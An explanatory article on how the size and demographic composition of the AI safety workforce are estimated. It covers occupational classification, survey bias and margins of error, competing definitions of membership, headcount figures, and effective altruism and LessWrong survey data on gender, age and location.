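# How the composition of the AI safety workforce is measured

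## Why there is no census of AI safety researchers

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, examine what goes on inside neural networks, and look for training methods that keep systems behaving as their developers intend. Non-technical staff work on governance, policy and advocacy. Many people in both groups work for AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, non-profit research organisations or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and some work independently, funded by grants.

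Nobody keeps a full list of AI safety researchers, and no government counts them. Anyone who wants to know the field's composition by gender, ethnicity, age, location, education or career background has to piece it together from data that other people collected, mostly for other purposes. These sources include a movement's survey of its own members, a training programme's application forms and the names on a set of papers. Each covers some researchers and misses others, which is partly why the published figures differ.

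### The missing occupational code

The US government publishes demographic data on established occupations, such as the ages of registered nurses. The data come mainly from large household surveys, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. People report their job alongside their age, gender, race and education, and coders then assign each job to one of 867 detailed occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which all federal agencies must use when they publish occupational statistics.

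The US Standard Occupational Classification has no entry for AI safety researchers. Jobs are classified by the work a person does. If a job fits two occupations, it is assigned to the one that needs more skill or, if they need the same skill level, the one that takes up more of the person's time. These rules would spread AI safety workers across several occupations. A technical researcher would most likely be classified as a "computer and information research scientist", code 15-1221. The head of a safety non-profit would go under management occupations, and a policy analyst might be placed among the political scientists or in one of the "All Other" categories, which cover jobs that fit no named occupation.

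Code 15-1221 is the closest match, but a poor one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* profile lists 40,300 US jobs in 2024, 29% of them in the federal government, with specialties ranging from programming languages to robotics. If 1,000 of those jobs were in AI safety, they would make up about one in forty. The people in them would barely affect the average age or share of women for the whole code, and nobody could work out their age or gender makeup from those overall figures.

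An occupation gets its own code only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. There is no fixed minimum size, because a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or places may show up in a survey where a larger, scattered one does not. Small occupations are still hard to sample, since a survey that reached one worker in every thousand would find, on average, one member of a thousand-person occupation. Household surveys also collect only a very brief description of each person's duties, and coders usually cannot go back for more. A coder who reads "I train and test machine learning models" cannot tell whether the person is a safety researcher or an engineer making the same models more capable. Employers describe the work more fully in business surveys, but those surveys mainly produce figures on employment, wages and benefits.

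The officials who maintain the classification ask anyone proposing a new occupation which degrees, licences and professional associations go with it. American physician assistants, for example, must have graduated from an accredited programme. AI safety has no licence, no register of practitioners and no common degree, and people enter it from computer science, mathematics, physics, philosophy and law, among other subjects. Apart from the problem of classification, the lack of a register makes the field harder to sample. Someone studying doctors can draw a sample from the medical register without waiting for a census.

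The SOC is being revised. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the first round of public comment closed in August 2024, the final codes are due in 2027, and agencies are due to start using them in 2028. As of January 2026, the date for publishing the recommended changes had not been set. After 2028 the government intends to consider revisions every ten years, so a field that misses this round may have to wait until 2038. Any SOC code would cover only people working in the United States.

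Other new kinds of work have the same problem. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) gives the example of the "biomechatronics technician", who keeps automated drug-making equipment running. Employers already advertise for this mix of skills and a college in North Carolina is preparing a course, but in government data the job is classed under older categories such as industrial machinery mechanics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that counts of AI workers based on occupational codes include everyone in occupations where only some people build AI, and leave out people who build AI in supposedly "non-AI" occupations.

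Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. They trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs from the text of job advertisements, then multiplied the share of advertisements that qualified in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. This assumes that advertised jobs and existing jobs have the same mix, which they acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles. CSET's older method greatly overstates the number because it counted entire occupations. It gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many.

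Even if the assumption held, the method would reveal little about the AI safety workforce. It would group technical safety researchers with half a million other developers and leave out most policy staff, and job advertisements don't record the age or gender of the people hired.

### Six kinds of source

With official statistics out of reach, people who study the field fall back on six kinds of source.

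| Source | Who can enter the data | Traits it usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Community survey | Anyone who sees the link and feels part of the community, such as effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reason), whether or not they work on AI safety | Gender, age, ethnicity, country, education and career, as respondents describe them |
| Researcher survey | Researchers whom the organisers invite, or who come across the survey in a channel that researchers use | Varies with the questionnaire; often gender, age, location and background, alongside opinions |
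| Programme statistics | People who apply to a training programme or take part in it | Whatever the form asks for, often gender, ethnicity, country and education; usually published only as totals |
| Staff lists | People whom an organisation names on its team page, or whom the compiler of a field directory counts | Name, job title and employer, sometimes location; gender only by inference |
| Online profiles | People who keep a public profile on a site such as LinkedIn | Job history, education and location; age and gender only by inference |
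| Research papers | Authors of papers that a search or a reader has labelled as AI safety | Name and affiliation, and from the affiliation a country; gender and ethnicity only by inference |

Data on age, gender and ethnicity are most reliable when people describe themselves, but the sources in the table that collect such data cover only people who choose to answer a survey or apply to a programme. Staff lists, profiles and papers do not depend on anyone agreeing to take part, but they contain little beyond names and careers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita note that profile data also leave out workers with no digital presence, though they expect this to matter less in a field as technical and as online as AI.

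### How a large sample can do worse than a small one

In survey research, the target population is the group that a figure describes, for instance everyone in the world with a paid job in AI safety (people disagree about who belongs in it). The sampling frame is the list or channel through which people can enter the data. Coverage error occurs when the frame leaves out part of the target population or includes people outside it. Nonresponse bias occurs when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Anybody who sees an opt-in survey can fill it in, so nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in the sample.

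In a hypothetical field of 2,000 researchers, 600 are women, or 30%. Half of the researchers read a certain web forum, 800 men and 200 women. An organiser posts a survey there and gets 500 replies, 425 from men and 75 from women. The survey therefore puts the share of women at 15%, half the true figure. Coverage error accounts for the drop from 30% to 20%, because women are only a fifth of the forum's readers. Nonresponse bias accounts for the drop from 20% to 15%, because 53% of the men who read the forum replied, compared with 38% of the women.

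A second organiser has a complete list of the field, draws 100 names at random and hears back from all of them. Of these, 27 are women. This survey has a fifth as many respondents as the first, but its estimate is off by 3 percentage points instead of 15.

The usual way to express uncertainty would point a reader to the wrong survey. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a random sample by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions. For a share p among n respondents, the standard approximation is

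p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the part after the ± sign is the margin of error. The small random survey gets an interval of about 18% to 36%, which contains the true 30%. The forum survey gets about 12% to 18%, which looks far more precise and is nowhere near the truth. More replies would not rescue it. If all 1,000 readers answered, nonresponse bias would vanish and the interval would shrink to roughly 17.5% to 22.5%, still well short of 30%.

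The formula covers only random sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), writing about election polls, argue that pollsters should report a total margin of error based on mean square error, which is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias. In the invented case, the typical total error, the square root of that sum, is about 15 points for the forum survey and under 5 for the random one. In a real survey nobody knows the bias, so Dominitz and Manski use the largest error possible under stated assumptions.

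Vaccination surveys illustrate this well because their results can be checked against government records. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of Indian adults from May to September 2021. The larger, a non-random sample with a median of 25,000 responses, overstated first-dose uptake by an average of 37%. The smaller, a designed survey of about 2,700 people, was off by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, and 29 of them differed from the benchmark by more than their confidence intervals allowed. Sampling error alone would normally have produced one or two such misses.

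The margin of error for an opt-in survey also lacks a firm basis. A random sample's margin of error follows from the mathematics of random selection, but, as Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains, an opt-in sample's has to rest on modelling assumptions about what other hypothetical samples would look like. The American Association for Public Opinion Research calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", in guidance that the pollster Langer (2026) quotes.

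OPRE (2024), a brief from a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, notes that coverage error is not well defined for such samples, since they have no sampling frame. In the invented case, the forum's readership served as a frame, and its size and gender split were known. A real organiser who shares a link on a few websites and mailing lists does not know how many researchers saw it, or how many of those were women. That organiser cannot calculate a response rate, or tell how much of the error comes from who saw the link and how much from who ignored it. The second organiser's method would avoid these problems, but it requires a complete list of the field, which does not exist.

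### Converting ratios to shares

Some sources give the gender balance as a ratio of men to women and others as a percentage of women. The percentage is the women's number in the ratio divided by the sum of both numbers, so 9 to 1 is 1 out of 10, or 10% women, and 2 to 1 is 1 out of 3, or 33%. A ratio of 2 to 1 is easy to misread as 50% women because there are half as many women as men. Dividing the men's share by the women's converts a percentage back to a ratio, so 25% women is 75 to 25, or 3 to 1.

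Ratios also distort comparisons when one group is small. A drop in the ratio of men to women from 19:1 to 9:1 raises the share of women by 5 percentage points, from 5% to 10%. A drop from 3:1 to 2:1 looks smaller but raises it by about 8 points, from 25% to 33%.

A ratio of men to women leaves out non-binary people. Suppose 100 people answer a question about gender, and 70 are men, 25 are women and 5 are non-binary. The ratio is 2.8 to 1, which makes women 26% of the men and women combined, but they are 25% of everyone who answered. If another ten respondents skipped the question, women would be 23% of all respondents. All three percentages are correct, and if a source does not state its denominator, its figure could be any of them.

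## Who counts as an AI safety researcher

The worked example above assumed a field of exactly 2,000 researchers. The real field has no agreed membership, so anyone collecting data on it must first decide who counts, and that decision alone can change the reported share of women or of people in China. Sources use four criteria: what people call themselves, who employs them, what they have published, and who has funded or trained them. Some sources combine two.

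### Four rules for membership

Community surveys rely on self-identification, which counts anyone who says they work on AI safety. This includes independent researchers, part-timers and engineers whose job titles never mention safety, but it can also include people who are only interested in the subject. One open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing...*, requires only a name, an email address and a LinkedIn profile or CV. The organisers pass the answers to employers who are hiring, which gives job-seekers more reason to reply than people settled in a job. Self-identification also misses people who do the work under another name and people who never see the question. Some organisers add an eligibility test, as the software company AE Studio did for its survey of alignment researchers.

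An employer rule counts people who work for an AI safety organisation or on a company's safety team. It includes staff such as accountants, unless whoever compiles the list removes them, and misses people who do safety work for an employer with another main purpose, such as a university department.

A research-output rule counts people as AI safety researchers if they have written a paper that a person or program has labelled AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started from 102,329 papers at twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper is "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure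 ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. Authors are labelled the same way, based on all their papers together.

If one paper is enough and mixed authors are included, 13,426 of those authors count as safety researchers. If an author needs at least two papers and no ethics matches, there are 1,233, less than a tenth as many.

Who counts also depends on which venues are included. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 (the last of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place). It found 2,328 safety papers, 26 of them about policy and governance. An output rule based on these conferences would leave out nearly all policy researchers, along with anyone who publishes mainly in reports, preprints or blog posts.

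The last rule counts people who have held a grant from an AI safety funder or attended a training programme. It captures students and independent researchers well but is poor at finding people on an ordinary salary. Of the roughly 2,300 conference safety papers whose full text the same project could retrieve, 120 acknowledge the foundation Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder is acknowledged in more than ten. A search for acknowledged grants would therefore find only a small part of the field. Counting by attendance also includes people who have since left the field, such as someone who finished a fellowship in 2022 and now works in finance.

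### Eight invented people under the four rules

The table applies one plausible version of each rule to eight invented people. The self-identification rule requires a person to tick "AI safety" in an English-language community survey. The employer rule requires their name to be on the staff page of an AI safety organisation or a publicly identified safety team. The output rule requires one paper at a major machine learning conference, and a classifier must label that paper as safety. The funding rule requires a grant from an AI safety funder or a place on a fellowship in the past two years.

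| Person | Self-identification | Employer | Research output | Funding or programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness professor who never uses the label (man) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Company engineer who spends a fifth of her time on safety (woman) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent researcher living on a grant (man) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Academic in Beijing (man) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Operations manager at a safety non-profit (woman) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
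| Fairness researcher (woman) | No | No | Depends | No |
| Government evaluator who tests new models (man) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Student on a safety fellowship (man) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Counted** | **5** | **2** | **3 or 4** | **2** |

Some of these answers depend on details that aren't in the table. The output rule misses the independent researcher because he posts his work on a forum, and the evaluator because his findings go into government reports. The academic in Beijing would call his work AI safety if asked, but he never receives the survey. The fellowship's staff page lists employees but not students.

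No one passes all four tests. The employer rule and the output rule include entirely different people, so comparing a staff count with an author count would be little help in measuring change over time or judging which figure is right. Seven or eight people pass at least one test, and four pass at least two.

The four rules also produce different compositions. Women are two of the five people counted by self-identification, one of the two counted from staff pages, and neither of the two counted by funding. The output rule counts no women among three authors, or one among four if fairness research is included. Only the output rule includes the academic in Beijing, so the other three would put the share of people in China at zero. These groups are tiny and invented, but the differences come entirely from the definition, because every respondent answered truthfully and every list was accurate.

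### The people most counts miss

Part-time contributors may outnumber full-time ones. Of Roytburg and Miller's 20,690 authors, 16,126 (78%) had only one paper in the collection. Some were starting a career in the field and others had worked on the subject once and moved on, but a list of papers doesn't show which are which. Counts in full-time equivalents (FTE) weight each person by the fraction of full-time work they do, so the engineer in the table would add 0.2. This is sensible for measuring how much work gets done, but a figure for the share of women has to count people, because an FTE count would record five women like this engineer as one.

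The evidence on academics outside the AI safety community is better, at least for papers. About five in six safety papers from the 2026 conferences had no link to a safety organisation or funder that the classification project tracks. The share of researchers without such a link may be different, since one person can write many papers and a single paper can have a dozen authors. Still, surveys of the organised community probably don't describe everyone who publishes on the subject.

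Company staff are visible mainly when they publish. Google DeepMind authors appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. People who monitor deployed models for misuse or test products before launch may never write a paper, and companies don't have to list them publicly, so outsiders can only guess how many there are.

Surveys on English-language forums can miss people who work in other languages. A Chinese academic who publishes in English at the main conferences enters an output-based count like anyone else, but is much less likely to see such a survey. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tracks Chinese papers on "frontier" safety, which concerns the most capable general-purpose models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous half-year and named 11 key research groups. The monthly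 figure rose from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Roytburg and Miller's collection has 3.2 distinct authors for every paper. A year of Chinese output at April's pace would be 684 papers, which at that ratio would involve about 2,200 authors. This estimate is rough, because April may have been a busy month and the ratio comes from other papers over a longer period. Many of those authors would also have written only one paper. But even half of the 2,200 would be a large group to leave out of a figure for where AI safety researchers live.

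The size of Chinese institutions outside the universities is harder to estimate. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported on a new safety department at the technology company ByteDance in October 2026. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about the association, despite its potential importance.

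Support staff such as operations managers, recruiters and finance staff belong to the AI safety workforce, but most people wouldn't call them researchers. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put about three quarters of the field in technical research and divided the rest between advocacy and research on strategy and governance, with no separate category for support staff. Staff pages do include them, so anyone using those pages to measure the gender balance of researchers has to remove support staff by job title. Otherwise the figure will cover everyone in the office.

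Nobody seems to have counted the people who applied for AI safety jobs or grants and then gave up. They aren't part of the workforce, but its composition is hard to interpret without knowing who they were. Suppose 300 men and 150 women apply for a first job in the field, and two years later half of the men and a third of the women work in it. A staff list would then show 150 men and 50 women, or 25% women, although women were 33% of the applicants. The list would also show 25% women if women had been a quarter of the applicants and had ended up working in the field at the same rate as men.

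### Whether fairness, ethics and security work belongs

The "depends" in the table reflects a long-running dispute. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety research grew out of philosophical arguments about human survival, and its researchers look for technical ways to keep systems under control. AI ethics researchers draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology to examine harm from existing systems, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. Both groups want AI that respects human values, but they disagree about which failures matter most.

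People on the ethics side make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. They argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI systems already harm, many of them in marginalised groups. A fairness researcher who accepts this has good reason to refuse the "AI safety" label, so a survey that relies on self-identification will miss her even if its organisers would include her.

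Some engineers make the opposite complaint, the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into specific changes to a model's design or training. There is also a practical reason to keep the count narrow. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, uses its headcount to argue that too few people work on the worst possible outcomes, and a count that included everyone who studies biased algorithms would not show how many people do that work. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* still calls present dangers such as biased systems "real and serious" and says many people should work on them.

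Supporters of a broad definition point to shared methods. Interpretability research, which studies how a model reaches its outputs, could expose a hidden dangerous goal or a racial bias. 80,000 Hours accepts that much of the work helps with both kinds of problem. Roytburg and Miller go further and argue that a truly safe system must also be just.

Their data give some support to both sides. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. A survey link that spreads from colleague to colleague would therefore cross between the groups less often than chance predicts. But 51% of these authors were mixed, so a strict boundary would divide the work of about half the regular contributors. A few keywords are a crude test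 of what someone works on, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller.

Adding the 7,264 pure ethics authors to the 13,426 authors with any safety matches makes the field 54% larger. It also changes the field's composition if the two groups differ in gender or background.

Whether to count security research is a similar but less heated question. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* puts ethics and fairness in a separate class but counts adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) as safety. These make up 584 of its 2,328 safety papers, or a quarter. One reason to include them is that a criminal who gets past a model's safeguards can do serious harm with it, and thieves who steal a model can remove the safeguards altogether. But a paper on fooling an image classifier may have little to do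 with catastrophe. The project acknowledges that its count can include narrow papers only vaguely relevant to realistic risks, and that language models are poor at judging such relevance.

What counts as safety work also varies by country. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes a testing platform run by a think tank inside China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its "safety" tests cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". A count based on whether employers call their work "safety" would include the people who run those tests, while a count limited to work on catastrophic risk would exclude most of them.

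### Why "a few thousand" can stand beside much smaller counts

The largest commonly cited headcount comes from 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025). It estimates that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks now", not all of whom focus on AI systems that might seek power. The later 80,000 Hours article gives the same number for people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all mental work.

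Other estimates are far lower. In January 2023 Hilton, also writing for 80,000 Hours, raised the organisation's estimate from 300 FTE to 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. A 2025 count of staff at AI safety organisations came to 1,100 FTE. 80,000 Hours, which cites that count, says it is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety.

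These numbers are compatible. Part of the gap between 400 and a few thousand is growth, since the estimates are more than two years apart. The rest comes from differences in what work counts as AI safety and whether the estimate counts people or full-time equivalents (FTE). Hilton counted work aimed directly at existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, while "major AI risks" is a looser category. Suppose that in one year 900 people work full time at self-described safety organisations, and 1,500 people elsewhere each spend a fifth of their time on the subject. The field then has 2,400 people but 1,200 FTE, and a compiler who looks only at safety organisations will find 900 people.

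The author counts also make an estimate of a few thousand plausible. Roytburg and Miller's data contain 3,561 authors with at least two papers and some safety content, but the data cover several years and some of these authors will have left the field since.

Unlike Hilton, neither 80,000 Hours article gives a range, and neither shows how it reached its figure. The figure is best read as an informed guess about the order of magnitude. It is also not broken down by gender, age or country. Multiplying a few thousand by the share of women in a survey of the effective altruism community, for example, would assume that the additional academics and company staff included in the figure have the same gender split as the survey's respondents.

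## Effective altruism and rationalist community surveys

The effective altruism (EA) and rationalist communities, which overlap and are both close to AI safety, regularly survey their members. EA steers many people towards AI safety careers. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong, whose users write about how to reason better and, increasingly, about AI. Both communities' surveys record age, gender and ethnicity, but most respondents don't work on AI safety.

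### How the EA Survey reaches people

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey. Its team ran the main survey between 2014 and 2022 and a supplement in 2023, according to its *2024 version of the EA Survey*, an appeal for money to run the survey again. A fund within the effective altruism movement had already put up half the cost.

Anyone who identifies with effective altruism, even loosely, can take part in the survey. The main section takes about ten minutes, and one respondent drawn at random gets $1,000 to give to charity. Questions cover gender, ethnicity, age, education, employment, place of residence, career plans and which problems respondents think matter most. Some topics, such as diet and religion, rotate between years to save space.

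The survey team emails past respondents and shares links through newsletters, forums, social media and local groups. Turnout varies a great deal even with the same recruitment methods. According to *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the team promoted the 2018 survey in all the same places as the year before, but the number of respondents rose from 1,837 to 3,537. The team also excludes some responses from its analysis. In 2019, 2,987 people took the survey, according to the demographic report in the *EA Survey 2019 Series*. The team cleaned the data and kept only people who accepted the basic ideas of effective altruism and considered themselves, however loosely, effective altruists, which left 2,513.

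Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the survey as a non-probability sample with little potential for correction by reweighting, because there are no reliable outside figures for the movement's true composition. Rethink Priorities instead tests how much the results vary with the link respondents used to reach the survey. In 2020, men made up 59% of those who arrived through a link shared by another respondent and 83% of those who had agreed in the previous survey to be emailed. Rethink Priorities considers that range far too wide to serve as bounds on the true figure, because no single channel could represent almost the whole movement. The range does show how much the overall percentage depends on the mix of channels.

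A random sample of the general public would avoid the problem in principle. The team once surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose and found around 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was. One to three of them seemed to have any real involvement. At that rate, finding 500 effective altruists would require surveying 1 to 3 million people.

### What the 2024 survey found

The latest full survey, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents, of whom 162 did not answer the gender question. Among those who did, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary and 0.9% preferred to describe themselves another way. Women were 24.3% of all respondents and 27.7% of men and women combined.

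Three quarters of respondents described themselves as White and 10.3% as Asian. The median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. Students made up 23.3% of the sample, and 56.7% of respondents had full-time jobs. Of the 1,652 people who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, partly because effective altruism has recruited heavily at universities such as Oxford and Harvard.

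Of the respondents, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. The two largest hubs, London (6.7%) and the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), together accounted for about one respondent in eight. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those, about 70 people, were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. The survey therefore almost entirely misses the Chinese authors in the previous section's estimate, who could number in the thousands.

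Local organisers can also affect the geographic breakdown of respondents, since an energetic group leader in a small community may persuade nearly every member to respond. Estonia, with just over a million people, accounted for 1.9% of the sample.

Engagement may also distort the results, since committed members are more likely to see the survey and complete it. In the UK, 41% of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 24% in the US. If the survey reached 40% of people in that category and 20% of everyone else, correcting for the difference would change the ratio of American to British members from 2.5:1 to about 2.8:1. The national split is therefore fairly robust to this bias, at least if the most engaged members are no more than twice as likely to respond.

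### The gender series since 2014

| Year | People who answered | Men | Women | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 1.6% |
| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 2.1% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 4.9% |

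The share of women rose between 2014 and 2018 and has since varied between 26% and 30%. It fell by 3 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, but the number of people answering the gender question also fell by 41%, with men down 39% and women down 47%. If another 79 women had answered in 2024, the ratio of men to women would have been the same as in 2022.

The two surveys also reached largely different people. About 90% of the 2022 respondents had logged in or left an email address, so the team could look for them in the 2024 survey. It could not match roughly three quarters of them. Some may have left the movement, skipped the survey, or used a different address.

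Changes in recruitment could explain the whole recorded rise in the share of men. Emails to past participants brought in 7.7% of respondents in 2022, and direct emails brought in 29.4% in 2024. These categories may not match exactly, but in 2020 respondents recruited by such emails were the most heavily male group, at 83% men. If that percentage held in both later years and 65% of all other respondents were men, the overall share of men would rise from about 66% to 70% without any change in the movement's gender balance, which is more than the recorded rise.

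The share of respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. Excluding respondents who came to the survey through the blog, the 2024 figure was 4.6%. Excluding them all overcorrects, since some would have found the survey anyway, but most of the apparent growth came from recruitment. Men were about three times as likely as women to have discovered effective altruism through the blog, so heavier recruitment there probably also raised the male share of respondents.

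Women make up a higher proportion of people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined earlier. The movement may now attract a higher proportion of women, or women may leave sooner than men, so that fewer remain among those who joined earlier. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because most people who have left don't answer it.

Another full survey would help show whether the 2024 fall was real. The team planned an interim survey for 2025 and a full one for 2026, but seems to have published no results from either so far. In February 2026, Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still summarised the 2024 data, and a reader asked why there had been no 2025 survey.

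Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported in September that the Trump administration had attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". This may complicate the next comparison. If AI safety researchers respond by no longer calling themselves effective altruists, the survey will stop counting them even though they still do the same jobs.

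### The 40% estimate

The EA Survey is opt-in, so it has no ordinary response rate. In another part of the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, Moss (2020) tried to estimate one from groups of roughly known size, comparing each group's size with the number of its members who took the 2019 survey.

| Group | Took the survey | Size of group | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff polled in a workspace shared by three EA organisations | 11 | 28 | 39% |
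| EA Forum members | 613 | 1,522 | 40% |
| Regular attendees of local groups | 907 | 2,124 | 43% |

Five of the largest local groups, checked separately, gave rates between 31% and 50%. Moss settled on about 40%.

Most people in these groups are heavily involved, so he applied the rate only to the 926 respondents who rated their own engagement at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Dividing 926 by 0.4 gave his estimate of 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists in the world in 2019.

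He then had to guess what share of people at level 3, who follow the movement's ideas but are less involved, the survey had reached. It had 733 respondents at that level, which implies a total of 2,443 people if it reached 30% of them, or 7,330 if it reached 10%. His model put the whole community, from level 3 up, at about 6,500 people, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000.

The three rates in the table agree closely, but each has problems. A random sample of 28 people would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points, and staff who answer a poll at work are probably also more likely to fill in surveys. The forum figure compares people who called themselves members with accounts that had viewed at least one post in the six months to May 2020, a period well after the survey. Group organisers tend to round their attendance up, which would make the true rate higher than 43%. The same person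 can also appear in two or three of the groups, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent checks would be.

Using a different group would have given a very different estimate. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had about 4,400 members, and 843 respondents to the 2018 survey, or 19% of that membership, said they belonged to it. If the same share of the whole community had responded, the community would have had around 13,000 people. Moss rejected this comparison because many people who take the pledge have no other contact with the movement. His reasoning is plausible, but it means the estimate depends on a prior judgment about who belongs to the community.

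Moss reviewed the work in January 2022 and thought it was mostly sound. He mainly regretted being too cautious. He had used a wide interval in case engaged members in general answered the survey more often than members of every group he had checked. He no longer thought this likely, which made the smaller estimates of the community's size less plausible. He added that repeating the method across years could measure growth, and a first attempt suggested that the number of highly engaged members had risen by about 14%.

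A 40% response rate is respectable for an opt-in survey, but it leaves plenty of room for error in the estimated gender balance. Suppose 40% of the movement answered in 2024 and 26.3% of them were women. The true share of women would be 22.5% if women were 20% of the people who didn't answer, and 31.5% if they were 35%. The estimated response rate doesn't indicate which figure is closer, because it measures only how many people answered.

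### From effective altruism to AI safety

A survey of effective altruists, however well conducted, covers a different population from the AI safety workforce. Many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, or support the movement only by donating. Such a survey also misses AI safety researchers outside the movement.

Concern about AI does not reliably indicate who works on it. Ballan reports that about 70% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered the 2024 questions on causes rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority. That is around 1,300 people. In the same survey, 28.7% of respondents said their main way of doing good was working full time on an important cause, and 8.6% said part time. These two groups total fewer than 800 people across all causes, so hundreds of those who gave AI a high priority must have been doing something else.

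Career plans come somewhat closer to measuring the workforce. The survey asked respondents for their main strategy for having an impact through their career, and the published results give the percentage of men and of women who chose each strategy. The last column below uses these percentages to estimate the share of women among the men and women who chose each one, assuming that all 1,318 men and 504 women in the gender data answered the career question.

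| Main career strategy | Men choosing it | Women choosing it | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20.2% | 14% | 21% |
| Earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18% |
| Building organisational skills | 7.8% | 13% | 39% |
| Community building | 5% | 8.5% | 39% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% | 41% |

About 266 of the 1,318 men (20.2%) and about 71 of the 504 women (14%) were in research. Women were therefore 21% of researchers (71 of 337), compared with 28% of all the men and women who answered. Applying the overall figure to researchers would overstate the share of women by about a third, even within the movement.

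Women in this sample chose organisational and communications work much more often than men did, so a staff list that includes support staff may well show a higher share of women than a count of researchers.

The 21% covers research on every cause, so it includes people who study malaria prevention or farmed fish welfare. The share among AI safety researchers could be lower if they come mostly from male-dominated subjects such as computer science. Respondents' views on which causes to prioritize provide little evidence either way. Women and non-binary respondents gave somewhat higher priority than men to climate change, mental health and global poverty, but Ballan describes the demographic differences as small compared with those between more and less engaged members. Respondents were also only stating a strategy when they chose research, so the 21% could include students with no research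 job.

No community survey appears to publish a breakdown of respondents who already work on AI safety, though this would measure the workforce's composition more directly. Rethink Priorities produces private analyses for groups that request them, so more detailed unpublished figures may exist. AE Studio limited its own EA survey to people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

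### The LessWrong census and the Astral Codex Ten survey

A volunteer runs the LessWrong census, a survey of the website's users, and its turnout varies even more than the EA Survey's. It drew 3,083 people in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The organiser had hoped for more than a thousand in 2024 and partly blamed the shortfall on a busy December, which left less time for promotion.

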